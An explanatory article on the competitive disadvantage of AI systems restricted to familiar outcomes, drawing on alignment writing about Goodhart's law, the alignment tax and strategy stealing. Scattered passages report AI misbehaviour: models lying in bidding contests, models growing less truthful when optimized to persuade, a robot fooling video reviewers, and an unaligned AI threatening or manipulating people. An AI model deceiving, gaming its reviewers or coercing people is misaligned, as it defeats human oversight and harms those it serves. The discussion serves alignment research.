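# Competitive pressure against AI systems restricted to familiar outcomes

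## What does it mean to restrict an AI to familiar outcomes?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) alignment try to make AI systems do what people want. Some of them propose that a powerful system should keep the world within the range of situations that people already know how to judge. A familiar outcome is a state of the world close enough to known ones that people can reach a settled judgment about it using their existing values. Examples include a cured patient and a cheaper train ticket. A restricted system is an AI system that its developers have designed or trained to avoid causing unfamiliar outcomes.

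The case for such a limit starts from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once somebody optimizes it strongly. *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five online posts from around 2021 by the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner, illustrates this with a school that wants to give its students a general education. A test of 100 questions correlates well with how much the students know. If the principal changes the school in whatever way raises scores, lessons will end up covering only those 100 questions, and the students will get a worse education even as their scores rise.

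Let G be the goal and M the measure, and suppose that M = G + noise. Picking the option with the highest M favors options where G is high, but it also favors options where the noise happens to be large. If G and the noise are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero, an option that scores 10 on the measure is worth only 5 on average. This problem is fairly mild, because the top-scoring option is still the best bet, even though it is probably worth less than its score. The problem is worse when M is very high. Such options tend to be unlike any on which people have checked the link between M and G, so the link may no longer hold. A powerful optimizer is good at finding these options.

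### When the true objective is ill-defined

In the school example, everybody can compare the test scores with the education and see that they differ. Steiner argues that this picture doesn't carry over to human values because people have no such fixed target inside them. A person is a physical system, and reading values off a physical system takes a model of it, with choices about what to do when, for instance, the person wants different things at different times. Steiner gives the example of a reluctant addict. One observer says that the addict wants heroin and another says that the addict does not, yet the two may agree on every fact about the addict's behavior.

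So Steiner restates the law to say that pushing the world to be extremely good according to one interpretation of human values often makes it bad according to other, equally reasonable interpretations. In ordinary conditions the interpretations give nearly the same answers, and it hardly matters which one an AI system uses. In strange conditions the answers diverge. Steiner compares this with Newtonian mechanics, which works well until speeds reach about a tenth of the speed of light, and writes of a preference's "domain of validity".

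Suppose a system has ten models of what someone likes to eat. Nine of them rate a certain meal 2 out of 10, and the last rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so a system that averages the ratings will serve this meal over any normal one. A system that gives more weight to the pessimistic models won't serve it, which is what Steiner wants.

Steiner acknowledges that this caution makes sense only if the ten models are not competing guesses at a hidden fact. If exactly one of them were true and nobody knew which, averaging would be the right policy. Someone who believes that people have true values, as yet undiscovered, can therefore see the limit as a decision to forgo great goods that may lie in the strange region. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post of the series, Steiner answers that there is no "indescribable heavenworld" hidden there, and that the whole notion of a human preference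 breaks down in such places.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, built a test case for this in *Beyond the human training distribution*. An AI runs a company and has to maximize its stock value. It switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown in part from cloned human brain tissue, and hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting. The public dislikes them, the government bans further production, and the company shuts down. As the AI planned from the start, this leaves the shareholders with the only such teddies in existence, which give them status and also turn out to be supportive listeners and excellent managers of their social media accounts.

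Armstrong wrote the story to be neither clearly ideal nor clearly disastrous, and expects readers to feel they need more time and information. Few people already have a view on the morality of such creatures, and the view they form may depend on which comparison comes to mind first, such as pets or servants. The outcome is unfamiliar because existing values don't settle whether it is good or bad, even though nothing in the story is large or violent.

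Armstrong wants AI systems to learn to extend human values to unfamiliar situations roughly as people do, rather than avoid those situations. A very capable system will meet them constantly, even as side effects of harmless plans. In *Value Generalisation 2* (2026), Armstrong says this is difficult mainly because there is no ground truth against which to test an extension of values, whereas observation can show that a factual model is wrong. Even so, Armstrong thinks that noticing an unfamiliar situation is valuable by itself, because the system can then stop or bring in a human. A restricted system needs that same ability. It also needs some tolerance for unfamiliar outcomes, so any workable limit will have to be a matter of degree. As one reader of *Goodhart: Endgame* pointed out in the comments, sometimes every available option is unfamiliar because the future differs from the past, especially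 if people want AI to invent new technologies.

### Conservative concepts and conservative plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, sketched one way to build such a limit in *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. He starts with a guessing game in which someone has a category of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it but 4, 14 and 28 do not. The simplest category that fits is "all odd numbers". "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is still simple but much narrower, and "all prime numbers between 3 and 19" is slightly more complicated and narrower still. The narrowest category is a list of the four numbers themselves, but it excludes any new number.

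A learner that settles on "all odd numbers" will accept −1 or 9 to the power of 999, which are odd but otherwise unlike the examples. A conservative concept fits the examples, stays simple, and includes as few other things as possible.

In Yudkowsky's burrito problem, developers want an AI to make a burrito that really is a burrito and is safe to eat. They show it five burritos and five other things. Under the simplest concept that separates the two groups, a burrito laced with botulinum toxin may well count as a burrito, because none of the five other things contained the toxin. The developers can add a botulinum burrito to the negative examples, but the AI's burrito could still contain ricin or, if they rule that out too, radioactive iodine. With a conservative concept, they don't have to think of every poison in advance, because the system stays close to the five good burritos, none of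 which was poisonous. The concept is just broad enough to allow a sixth burrito that isn't a molecular copy of the others.

A conservative concept limits what the system makes, and a conservative plan limits how the system makes it. A conservative planner makes a burrito by buying the ingredients at a store and cooking them, even if it could build nanomachines that assemble one from scratch. In Yudkowsky's other illustration, from a computer game, the AI can fly but pushes its box along the ground because the human players in the examples moved that way.

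A firm gives up much less by restricting its AI to familiar outcomes than by also restricting it to familiar methods. The AI could make a burrito by any new process, as long as the burrito and the rest of the world were ordinary afterward. If making the burrito left the surrounding county in a condition that nobody knew how to judge, the outcome would not be familiar. Whether a firm can keep all of its rivals' methods and limit only the results is close to a question that alignment researchers discuss under the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that well-intentioned actors can copy any strategy a rival uses to gain influence and decide later what to do with that influence.

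Yudkowsky also allows exceptions. If the nanomachine is the better route, with a lower impact and fewer side effects than any other plan, the system can flag that step as unusual and ask a human to check it before acting. This makes the limit less rigid but takes human time, and the protection is only as good as the human's judgment of an unusual step.

Yudkowsky does not consider any of this a solution. A strong enough optimizer may search out the oddest thing that still counts as conservative, and a developer who relies on conservatism to prevent disasters needs it to have no loopholes. In the discussion below the Arbital entry, one commenter summarized the idea as a simple classifier that treats a false positive as a hundred times worse than a false negative. Yudkowsky had already resisted a similar summary because every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives and the hard part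 is how. Still, the summary helps show where a competitive disadvantage would come from. A false negative here is an option that people would have been happy with but the restricted system passed up, and a rival without the limit can take it.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) presents a mathematical version of the idea, an idealized agent that assumes the worst about what it does not know. With a probability that its designers can set as high as they like, the agent avoids causing any unprecedented event within a chosen class of events, and nobody has to define "bad" for it. It also does at least as well as a mentor. These results are encouraging, but the design is practical only in very simple settings, and doing at least as well as a mentor does not ensure that the agent will keep up with a rival that has moved well past the mentor.

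### What supporters of the limit concede

Steiner favors conservatism about pushing the world into unfamiliar states but also sees drawbacks. Several proposals are meant to stop an AI system from having any large effects. Steiner writes in *Goodhart: Endgame* that these help to keep the world in familiar territory, but "can be a heavy cost if we want to make renovations to the galaxy". That drawback would affect humanity over a very long run, but would hardly affect a firm competing for customers this year.

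One way to keep a system's judgment sound in odd situations is to have it imitate human patterns of thought, only faster, longer and better. Steiner thinks this would do rather well against Goodhart's law, but that it might force a tradeoff between competitiveness and reasoning that is recognizably human. Developers can push such a system only so far beyond the human level before its overall behavior may stop reflecting the values of its human-like parts. A developer who cares about this has to stop there, which leaves less careful rivals free to go further.

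Earlier in the series, Steiner makes a similar concession about quantilizers, systems that consider a range of everyday plans and choose at random among the best of them, say the top 1%. This keeps them from seeking out the one freakish plan with the highest score, but Steiner judges that it also makes them poor optimizers on the kind of problem that people find hard. All of these estimates come from a sympathetic critic and have no numbers attached, and tests on working systems may show a smaller or larger loss in performance.

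### The alignment tax and three kinds of competitiveness

Alignment researchers call costs of this sort the alignment tax, meaning the extra cost in performance, money or time of an AI system that does what people want, compared with one built without that care. The *Alignment Tax* entry on the forum LessWrong describes two extremes. With no tax, developers lose nothing by aligning a system, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment removes all of the system's performance, and the choice is between an unaligned AI and no AI. The real figure presumably lies in between. EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry summarizes two responses distinguished by Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher. People can pay the tax, by persuading individual actors or by coordinating, or they can try to reduce it through better technical methods.

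A single figure hides what kind of disadvantage a system suffers. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates the following:

- A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as competing systems.
- It is cost-competitive to the extent that it is as cheap as they are, or cheaper, to build and run.
- It is date-competitive to the extent that its developers can create it as soon as the competing systems, or not much later.

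Which of these matters depends on the competition. If the first AI project to cross some threshold gains a decisive advantage, a system that is twice as capable and half the price but takes 100 days longer to build will lose. In an economy that changes over decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, and performance and cost decide who wins. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, later divided the tax in much the same way in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes. He also suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computing it takes to win it back. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart has a tax of 100%.

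Kokotajlo applied the three kinds of competitiveness to a system similar to the restricted one, an AI that deliberately avoids having a big impact on the world. Kokotajlo's "hot take" is that such a system would be cheap enough, arrive fairly soon, and perform well enough in a slowly changing economy. But Kokotajlo expects it to perform badly in a struggle between powerful factions, because an AI that advises world leaders has to have a big impact to be useful.

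Only part of this applies to a system restricted to familiar outcomes, because impact and familiarity are different things. Armstrong's teddies are a small change that nobody knows how to judge, so the system would have to refuse it. Wiping out malaria would be an enormous change, but the system could do it because nearly everybody already welcomes it. Such a system may well lose less than a low-impact system does, depending on how often the winning move in a contest leads to an unfamiliar outcome.

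The effect of the limit also depends on who else accepts it. If a law or treaty made every developer and state accept it, they would all share any disadvantage. The harder case is unilateral restraint, in which one competitor accepts the limit while competing with unrestricted rivals, the firms or states whose AI has no such limit. The competitive gap is how much worse the restricted system then does on whatever decides the contest, such as revenue, research speed or military strength. The question is whether the limit survives under unilateral restraint.

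## Why would a restricted system be expected to lose?

The argument that restricted systems will lose has three steps. An unrestricted rival can do everything a restricted system can do and more, so at any moment it should do at least as well. If the extra options let it grow even slightly faster, the difference compounds. Buyers, investors and armies then favor whatever does better, other developers copy it, and the restriction disappears. Each step is plausible but depends on conditions that may not hold.

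### A larger set of options

The familiar outcomes are a subset of all the outcomes a system could bring about, so on any measure of success the best familiar outcome cannot beat the best outcome overall. If the most profitable familiar outcome is worth $100 million to a firm, an unrestricted rival can pursue that outcome too, and it may also find an unfamiliar one worth $120 million. The restricted firm would then make $20 million less than its rival. It loses nothing if the most profitable outcome happens to be familiar.

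Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes this argument about rules in general in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He compares AI agents told "never break the law" with agents told "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents with the looser rule may rarely commit a crime, but they have an advantage whenever a crime would benefit them and go unnoticed. Hendrycks expects them to outperform the others "because they have more options".

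The example only partly applies. Stealing a trade secret is a familiar act that people have long agreed is wrong. A system restricted to familiar outcomes would need a separate rule against theft, as would any law-abiding rival. The restriction removes other options, such as Armstrong's company that makes semi-sentient teddy bears, and it is much harder to say how much money or power those options would bring.

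The rival also has to find the better option. Suppose each system can examine 1,000 plans before it acts, one familiar plan in 100 is good, and only one unfamiliar plan in 10,000 is. The restricted system will find about ten good plans. If unfamiliar plans outnumber familiar ones by 99 to 1 and the rival samples blindly from all of them, it will probably find none. A sensible rival would start with the familiar plans, so the wider choice needn't hurt it, but it helps only if the rival has some idea where to look among the unfamiliar ones. This is one reason to expect the competitive gap to grow as systems get better at searching.

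The rival also has to judge the options it finds, and Goodhart's law applies to its choices too. In the earlier bell-curve example, an option that scored 10 was worth only 5 on average. If the best familiar option scores 7, and people have checked such options often enough to trust the score, a rival that picks the 10 ends up with less on average. This protects the restricted competitor only if the contest rewards real worth. If customers buy based on the score, the rival still wins the sale.

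Experiments with language models have had mixed results. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), models bid against one another under rules that either allowed deception or didn't mention it. Allowing deception made the models lie more often but didn't help them win. In multi-round contests, strong non-reasoning models won 80% of the time when the rules didn't mention deception and 66% when the rules allowed it. But the models lied often in both conditions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much a ban on deception would have hurt their chances of winning.

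El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimized language models to win over audiences in settings such as sales, elections and social media. The models became less aligned even when they were instructed to stay truthful, which suggests that these contests reward some behavior that rules forbid. But a misleading advertisement is a familiar outcome, and the experiments didn't test options that people don't know how to judge.

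### How a small disadvantage compounds

Suppose a restricted competitor and its rival start at the same size, and the restricted one grows at a continuous annual rate g while the rival grows at g + d. After t years, the ratio of the restricted competitor's size to its rival's is e^(gt)/e^((g+d)t) = e^(−dt), which depends only on the gap d. This ratio halves every (ln 2)/d years, which is about 35 years if d is 2 percentage points and 3.5 years if d is 20. After the first halving, the restricted competitor has a third of their combined size.

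| Restricted side's share of the total | Years if it grows 2 points slower | Years if it grows 20 points slower |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 33% | 35 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 69 | 6.9 |
| 11% | 104 | 10 |
| 1% | 230 | 23 |

A shrinking share is not always a defeat. A firm that grows at 5% a year is more than five times bigger after 35 years, so its owners may be content even if its share of the market has dropped from a half to a third. A state in an arms race has more reason to worry about a shrinking share, because what matters is its strength compared with its enemy's.

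Unlike slower growth, a one-off loss leaves the restricted side with a constant share of the total. Suppose two sides start out equal, the limit immediately shrinks the restricted side by 20%, and both then grow at the same rate. The restricted side stays at 0.8 times the size of the other, or 44% of the total. For the first 11 years, this share is smaller than if the restricted side had instead grown 2 percentage points a year slower, and after that it is larger.

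This relies on growth being exponential. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI made growth speed up as economies got bigger, so that a larger economy always grew faster than a smaller one. In that case an early lead would widen by itself, and a one-off loss would compound. In Forethought's illustrative equation, a competitor that starts at 80% of its rival's size falls to 29% by the time the rival has grown tenfold, and to about 4% by the time the rival has grown a hundredfold.

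Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much, as Forethought acknowledges. The illustration also leaves out trade and copying. Countries behind the technological frontier have often grown faster than the leader because they could adopt inventions without making them, and the Chinese company DeepSeek drew on American companies' training techniques to build its R1 model. The strategy-stealing assumption concerns how much a restricted developer can catch up by copying. But copying a technique doesn't help when the limit forbids what the technique is for.

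### Is the cost paid once?

The restricted side may suffer a one-off loss or a lasting drag, depending on how the burden of the limit changes as AI systems become more capable. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) offers a way to think about this by considering how much safety work would avert the danger at each level of a dangerous technology's capability. The safety tax at a given level is the ratio of safety investment to capability investment, so a 10% tax means spending a tenth as much on safety as on capabilities.

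Some problems have a solution that people find once and then apply cheaply, such as using fire-resistant building materials. Others need continued investment. In computer security, for example, each advance in the underlying systems opens new ways to attack them. Many cases fall in between. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they still reduce efficiency slightly with every use. Cotton-Barratt thinks that the peak height of the tax matters most for whether people can coordinate to pay it, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and the level at which the tax finally settles. The final level matters because competition will have had time to weaken anyone who pays more than they must.

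In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) expects the safety tax to be low while AI systems are about as smart as people, to peak when they are mildly or moderately superintelligent, and then to fall. The tax would fall because researchers should eventually learn to build minds that think safely by design and need little supervision.

A limit on unfamiliar outcomes probably also puts a system at little disadvantage at first. A system that books train tickets loses nothing, because everything it can bring about is familiar. As systems become more capable, more of what they could do is strange, and the limit rules out more. But Cotton-Barratt's reason for expecting the disadvantage to shrink later doesn't obviously apply here. In the comments, Will Aldred doubted that superintelligent systems would be good at philosophy by default. Cotton-Barratt answered that the argument depends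 only on skill at questions that ultimately have empirical answers, and doesn't cover questions with no empirical grounding, such as those in metaethics. How to judge an unfamiliar outcome may well be a question with no empirical answer, since Armstrong complained that there is no ground truth to test an extension of values against.

The disadvantage could also shrink as people make up their minds about new things, as they did about organ transplants, and unfamiliar outcomes become familiar. How much it shrinks depends heavily on how quickly this happens. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all of a rival's growth comes from outcomes that were unfamiliar when they first became possible. If people always take two years to reach a verdict, the restricted side does everything two years later. At a growth rate of 10% a year, it stays at 82% of its rival's size forever.

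If people settle new questions only 80% as fast as the rival raises them, the delay grows to two years after a decade and four after two decades. The restricted side then grows at 8% a year instead of 10%, and its odds halve every 35 years. If AI pushed the rival's growth to 100% a year, the same 80% pace would leave a gap of 20 percentage points, and the odds would halve every 3.5 years. These figures overstate the disadvantage, because a lot of growth comes from doing familiar things more cheaply. But they show why a limit that is tolerable in a slow economy might be ruinous in a fast one.

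The disadvantage may also be limited to a few tasks. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that developers could reserve expensive, very safe agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such agents cost ten times as much as ordinary ones and do 1% of the work, the total bill rises by 9%. Unfamiliar outcomes could be similarly rare, in which case most of a firm's business would be unaffected. But the expensive agents in the post still do the risky tasks, while a restricted system would not do the unfamiliar ones at all. If the forbidden 1% includes the invention that wins the market, the firm could lose much more than 1% of its business.

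### A cost that better alignment may not remove

Alignment researchers often hope to shrink the alignment tax with better methods. In a 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that the term can cover. The first is that it may be harder to point an AI at good values than at something easy to measure, such as clicks. The second is that even if researchers solve the first problem completely, good values may still be a handicap because of what they contain. Carlsmith's example is deontological constraints, which are rules against certain acts whatever the benefits. An AI that reliably refuses to lie or steal has a disadvantage against one that does both when it helps. Technical work on alignment aims at the first problem, and solving it would leave the second unchanged.

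A system restricted to familiar outcomes would be at a disadvantage mostly because of the restriction itself, rather than the expense of making the system follow it. Suppose a developer could build, at no extra expense, an AI that does exactly what the developer intends. If the developer intends it to avoid unfamiliar outcomes, it will pass up even the profitable ones, and more reliably than a less well aligned system would. Carlsmith also suggests that agents that are less reflective or cautious may have a competitive advantage even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. For instance, a rival that doesn't check whether an outcome is familiar saves the time that checking takes.

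Better methods would still remove part of the disadvantage, because a restricted system that is better at recognizing familiar outcomes will refuse fewer harmless options. Developers could even drop the restriction if AI systems learned to extend human values to unfamiliar situations, as Armstrong hopes, though in Steiner's view there is no correct extension to learn when conditions are strange enough.

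### Selection among competing AI systems

Hendrycks uses three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin that are enough for natural selection to operate, in living things or anything else: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI development seems to meet all three, since companies build different systems with different rules, developers base new models on old ones and imitate successful rivals, and users adopt some systems more than others. Hendrycks concludes that building some safe AIs isn't enough, because other developers will build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them.

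Hendrycks cites the history of AI as a precedent. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself and could also learn Go, but people can't read its reasoning in the same way. Hendrycks says developers gave up that control because they were competing to build the most impressive models.

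*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, makes a similar comparison. It argues that companies that choose not to adopt AI would probably lose to those that do, just as a clothing company with manual looms could not keep up with one that had industrial looms.

In both cases, the handicap affects everything the competitor does. A hand weaver is slower at every piece of cloth, and a program with rules that people can read is weaker in every game. Restricting AlphaZero to familiar outcomes would not have weakened it, because a won chess game is a familiar outcome. The restricted developer is more like a mill that has industrial looms but declines to make one kind of cloth. It will go out of business only if enough buyers want that cloth and can get it elsewhere.

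In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich dispute the analogy between AI competition and natural selection. Lewontin's conditions also hold for dog breeding, and breeders have produced many gentle, obedient dogs by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. The traits that selection favors therefore depend on who is selecting and what they want. Humans still decide which AI models to build, copy and release, so Boudry and Friederich compare AI to a domesticated species. They accept that an AI that copied itself without human supervision would be a grave danger, and that domesticated AI could also be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems for lethality much as some people breed dogs to fight.

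The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels find this too reassuring. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they object that selection continues after a system leaves its developer. A firm may select for docility, but platforms then select for engagement, attackers for offensive power, and markets for speed of release. Boudry replies that people still make these choices, and that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one dangerous type. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Szathmáry and Steels cite the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm.

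Whether selection is blind makes little difference to a restricted system. If a purchasing manager deliberately picks a more profitable system, the restricted one still loses a customer. Boudry's argument does show, however, that whether the limit survives depends on what the people choosing care about. If they dislike outcomes they don't know how to judge, selection could favor the restricted system. But as Carlsmith said when asked about markets, they meet people's preferences in proportion to how much money those people have, and the people who find an outcome disturbing may not be the ones paying for it.

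Winning one contest doesn't show that a system would win others. Carlsmith doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. An unrestricted system might win a contest to invent the strangest new weapon but have no advantage in tax accounting, where every acceptable result is a familiar one. A restricted system's disadvantage also depends on which rivals it actually faces. Carlsmith admitted to a questioner that it is a little unfair to choose, from all possible values, the ones that would beat good values, because the real competitors may never have them. A restricted firm may lose very little to rivals that are also cautious, for example because they fear lawsuits.

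## Can a restricted developer copy its rivals' methods and limit only the results?

A restricted developer would have little reason to fall behind if it could grow in all the ways its rivals do and limit only how it eventually uses its wealth and power. The best-known version of this argument is Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Christiano was writing about humans competing with AI systems that have bad goals, but much of the reasoning also applies to firms that accept a limit.

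### Growing first and deciding later

Christiano hopes that if unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest, at least 99% of the universe's resources will, on average, go to things that humans like. The argument, from fellow alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each ends up with as much as the AI, and the humans together keep their 99%.

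Copying rivals' methods while limiting the results relies on the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans can use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money. Flexibility matters a great deal because people don't yet know what they want in the very long run. They have no use for a plan to fill the universe with paperclips, but they can copy the part that makes money, except that, as Christiano puts it, "the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead".

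The term "strategy stealing" comes from game theory. In tic-tac-toe, where an extra mark on the board never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could mark any square and then follow that strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible. The first player doesn't need to see the second player's plan, because the same plan is available to both.

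Carlsmith explains the idea by separating labor from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard's work serves the parents' values. If AI systems do the work of making money and fighting wars, slow and hesitant people could still own the proceeds. Carlsmith finds this picture strange in many ways but worth examining.

A restricted developer that followed this advice would let its AI do research, trade and design factories just as its rivals do, but save the proceeds until people had decided about the stranger ways of spending them. It would grow as fast as its rivals, so it would avoid the compounding disadvantage.

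A firm's growth depends on what it sells along the way, and a product is already an outcome for the people who buy it. A firm that puts off selling something like Armstrong's semi-sentient teddy bears also puts off the revenue. Waiting doesn't slow the firm's growth if the unfamiliar thing is only a final use of wealth, like the paperclips, but it doesn't help if the unfamiliar thing is the source of the wealth.

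A restricted developer's ability to copy its rivals also depends on its size. Christiano notes that a majority can copy a minority's strategies but not always the other way around. If a rival gains by working mainly with people who share its values, a smaller competitor with rarer values, such as a restricted firm with 5% of the market, can't do the same. Even a large majority doesn't last if the limit slows growth. A restricted side that starts with 99% and grows 20 percentage points a year slower than the rest falls to half after 23 years.

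Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough that people can basically act as if it were, and then worry about the exceptions. Most readers who answered a poll attached to the post were more doubtful. Of the 23 who put a probability on this conclusion, 18 gave it less than 50%, and the median was 28%.

### Where copying breaks down

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The most important is a failure to solve alignment. If people can build very capable AI but can't choose its goals, building one is a good plan only for someone who happens to share the goals it ends up with. A restricted developer has to solve this problem first, because its AI must reliably follow the limit. Even then, several of the other failures would remain.

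Reckless competitors, who don't mind if the world is destroyed, can use productive but risky strategies that careful competitors won't copy. Christiano doesn't think this matters much for extinction risk, because people who want to kill everyone could do it far more easily than reckless people could by accident, though new technology might change that.

Almost any ambitious plan has some chance of leading to an unfamiliar outcome, so a restricted developer has to decide how much of a chance to accept. Suppose it rejects any plan with more than a 1% chance, and ten rivals each accept a 10% chance. On average, one of the ten rivals causes an unfamiliar outcome, and the other nine earn extra profit from their riskier plans. The gamble may not be worthwhile if the unfamiliar outcome mostly hurts the firm that caused it, but if it affects everybody, the restricted developer suffers from risks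 that it refused to take.

Copying a rival's methods can also fail because humans are fragile. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people need, and it would have less to lose than people would. Christiano points out that machines could instead be the more fragile side, since they depend on complicated infrastructure. Human fragility matters little between firms, because an unrestricted rival also has human owners, staff and customers. It matters more in a war, or against an AI system that is no longer under anyone's control.

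A rival can also change what people want instead of hurting them. If an AI system takes its idea of a good outcome from its owner, anyone who manipulates the owner has in effect taken over the system. People could protect themselves by talking to outsiders only under tight controls, but Christiano says they may not be willing to do so. A restricted system would also be vulnerable, because its limit depends on people's values staying the same.

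People also have preferences that conflict with gaining influence as fast as possible. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI with 1% of the resources spends its whole share on influencing the future, while humans with the other 99% spend only a tenth of their share on it. The AI could end up with about 10% of the influence. Christiano expects this to be mostly a one-time advantage that doesn't compound.

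Some of these preferences concern how people get their resources. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI alignment, suggested in the comments that the best way for an unaligned AI to gain resources might involve running many computer processes that suffer. An AI might even choose such a method so that humans couldn't copy it, though Christiano wasn't sure this was possible. Carlsmith similarly worries that the most competitive strategy might involve exploitation or tyranny. A restricted developer has this kind of preference if its limit covers the states the world passes through as well as the final one. It might then have to turn down a strange but very productive factory even if the factory's products were ordinary.

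Carlsmith also lists the possible advantage of less reflective or less cautious agents among the failures, and imagines an agent whose strategy causes a lot of suffering. The agent would see that this was wrong if it thought about it, but it never does. A commenter on the talk gives the example of a race to launch space probes, which could disadvantage people who want to reflect first. Flexible influence is supposed to avoid this problem, because a competitor can claim the resources now and reflect later. But a restricted system can do that only if claiming them has familiar results.

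### Three ways to limit a drug company

How much a restricted developer can copy depends on what exactly the limit covers. Suppose that a drug company asks its AI to relieve chronic back pain, and that there are three possible treatments, with invented sales figures:

- A better combination of existing painkillers would bring in $200 million a year.
- A new molecule that calms the nerves involved would bring in $1 billion.
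- An implant that diverts the pain into a piece of laboratory-grown brain tissue, which may or may not feel it, would bring in $1.25 billion because it works for more patients.

Everybody knows how to judge relief from back pain, but few people have a settled view about the tissue. The implant therefore leads to an unfamiliar outcome, and an unrestricted rival sells it.

The company could limit only the AI's ends, letting it use any method as long as the outcome is familiar. It could limit the AI's means, letting it use only known methods, much as in conservative planning. Or it could limit ends and add human review, letting the AI take unusual steps once people have approved them.

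| Limit | Best product allowed | Sales per year | Share of the rival's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the rival) | Implant | $1.25 billion | 100% |
| Limit on ends | New molecule | $1 billion | 80% |
| Limit on ends with human review | New molecule, after a delay | $1 billion | 80% |
| Limit on means | Existing painkillers | $200 million | 16% |

With the limit on ends, the company loses only the implant, and it would have lost nothing if the implant had sold worse than the molecule. The company loses far more with the limit on means, because that limit rules out most of what makes a capable AI worth having.

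The faster the AI works, the larger the share of the project that review takes up. Suppose the AI's plan has 200 unusual steps, a team of reviewers needs three days to check each one, and the company has ten teams. Review then takes 60 days and costs about $164 million in delayed sales, plus the reviewers' pay. If the AI needs 600 days to develop the drug, review makes the project 10% longer. If a later AI needs only six days, the same review makes the project take eleven times as long. And if the reviewers wrongly reject a step that the molecule requires, the company can sell only the existing painkillers.

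This matters less in the real pharmaceutical industry, where regulators already require every seller of a new drug to test it for years. Sixty days of extra review add little to that delay. In software or financial trading, rivals don't have to wait for a regulator.

The limits also leave different risks open. Under the limit on ends, someone has to predict that the outcome will be familiar, and predictions are least reliable for molecules unlike any that people have tested. The outcome also includes everything the project leaves behind, such as new laboratory equipment that could also make a nerve poison. And the limit rules out neither an addictive molecule nor theft, because both are familiar.

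Restricting an AI to familiar methods doesn't guarantee good results. Doctors in the United States helped cause an epidemic of addiction by prescribing familiar opioid painkillers. Familiar methods can also lead to unfamiliar outcomes if an AI uses them on a large enough scale. A very persuasive system using ordinary sedatives and advertising might leave half a country mildly sedated from adolescence on, and people have no settled view about such a society.

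Steiner writes in *Goodhart: Endgame* that human review works, though slowly, as long as people understand what the AI is doing, and "fails dramatically" when they don't. In Steiner's example, people trained a robot to pick up a ball by judging its attempts on video. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, which fooled them.

### Strategies that people can't follow

Wei Dai's main objection to Christiano was that an unaligned AI might find a long-term strategy that the humans' AI can't copy, for instance because it is trying to satisfy people who can't understand why the strategy is useful. Christiano answered that the humans' AI doesn't need to observe the strategy, because it "uses whatever procedure the unaligned AI originally used to find that strategy". If a rival found its plan by searching through ten million possibilities, a restricted developer could run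 a similar search.

Dai asked how the two AIs could run the same search when the unaligned AI is looking for the best route to a definite long-term goal and the humans' AI only follows its users' short-term wishes. Christiano replied that even an AI that understood nothing about its user could look for a strategy useful for many different long-term goals. In Christiano's sense, a short-term wish is closer to "make me money, and make sure that I stay in control of it" than to "start a car company".

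Dai wasn't satisfied. Someone playing chess against a superhuman AI may know that the AI is getting into a better position, but this knowledge helps only as a reason to hand over every move to another AI that plays directly to win. Dai sees a fundamental tension between respecting users' limited judgment and keeping up with rivals in the long run. An AI that takes only actions people understand can't match a superhuman strategy. It has a better chance if it takes actions that people can merely evaluate, with help from other AI systems, and Dai guessed that Christiano had this in mind. The two didn't reach agreement, and Christiano admitted to perhaps skipping too many steps for readers to follow.

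For a restricted developer, the objection is a much stronger argument against human review than against a limit on ends. A chess player who limits only the ends can let an AI choose every move, because a won game is a familiar outcome however strange the moves were. But chess has rules that determine when the game is over and who has won. A company has to judge in advance whether a plan will lead to a familiar outcome, and if nobody can follow the plan, the company has to rely on an AI's judgment.

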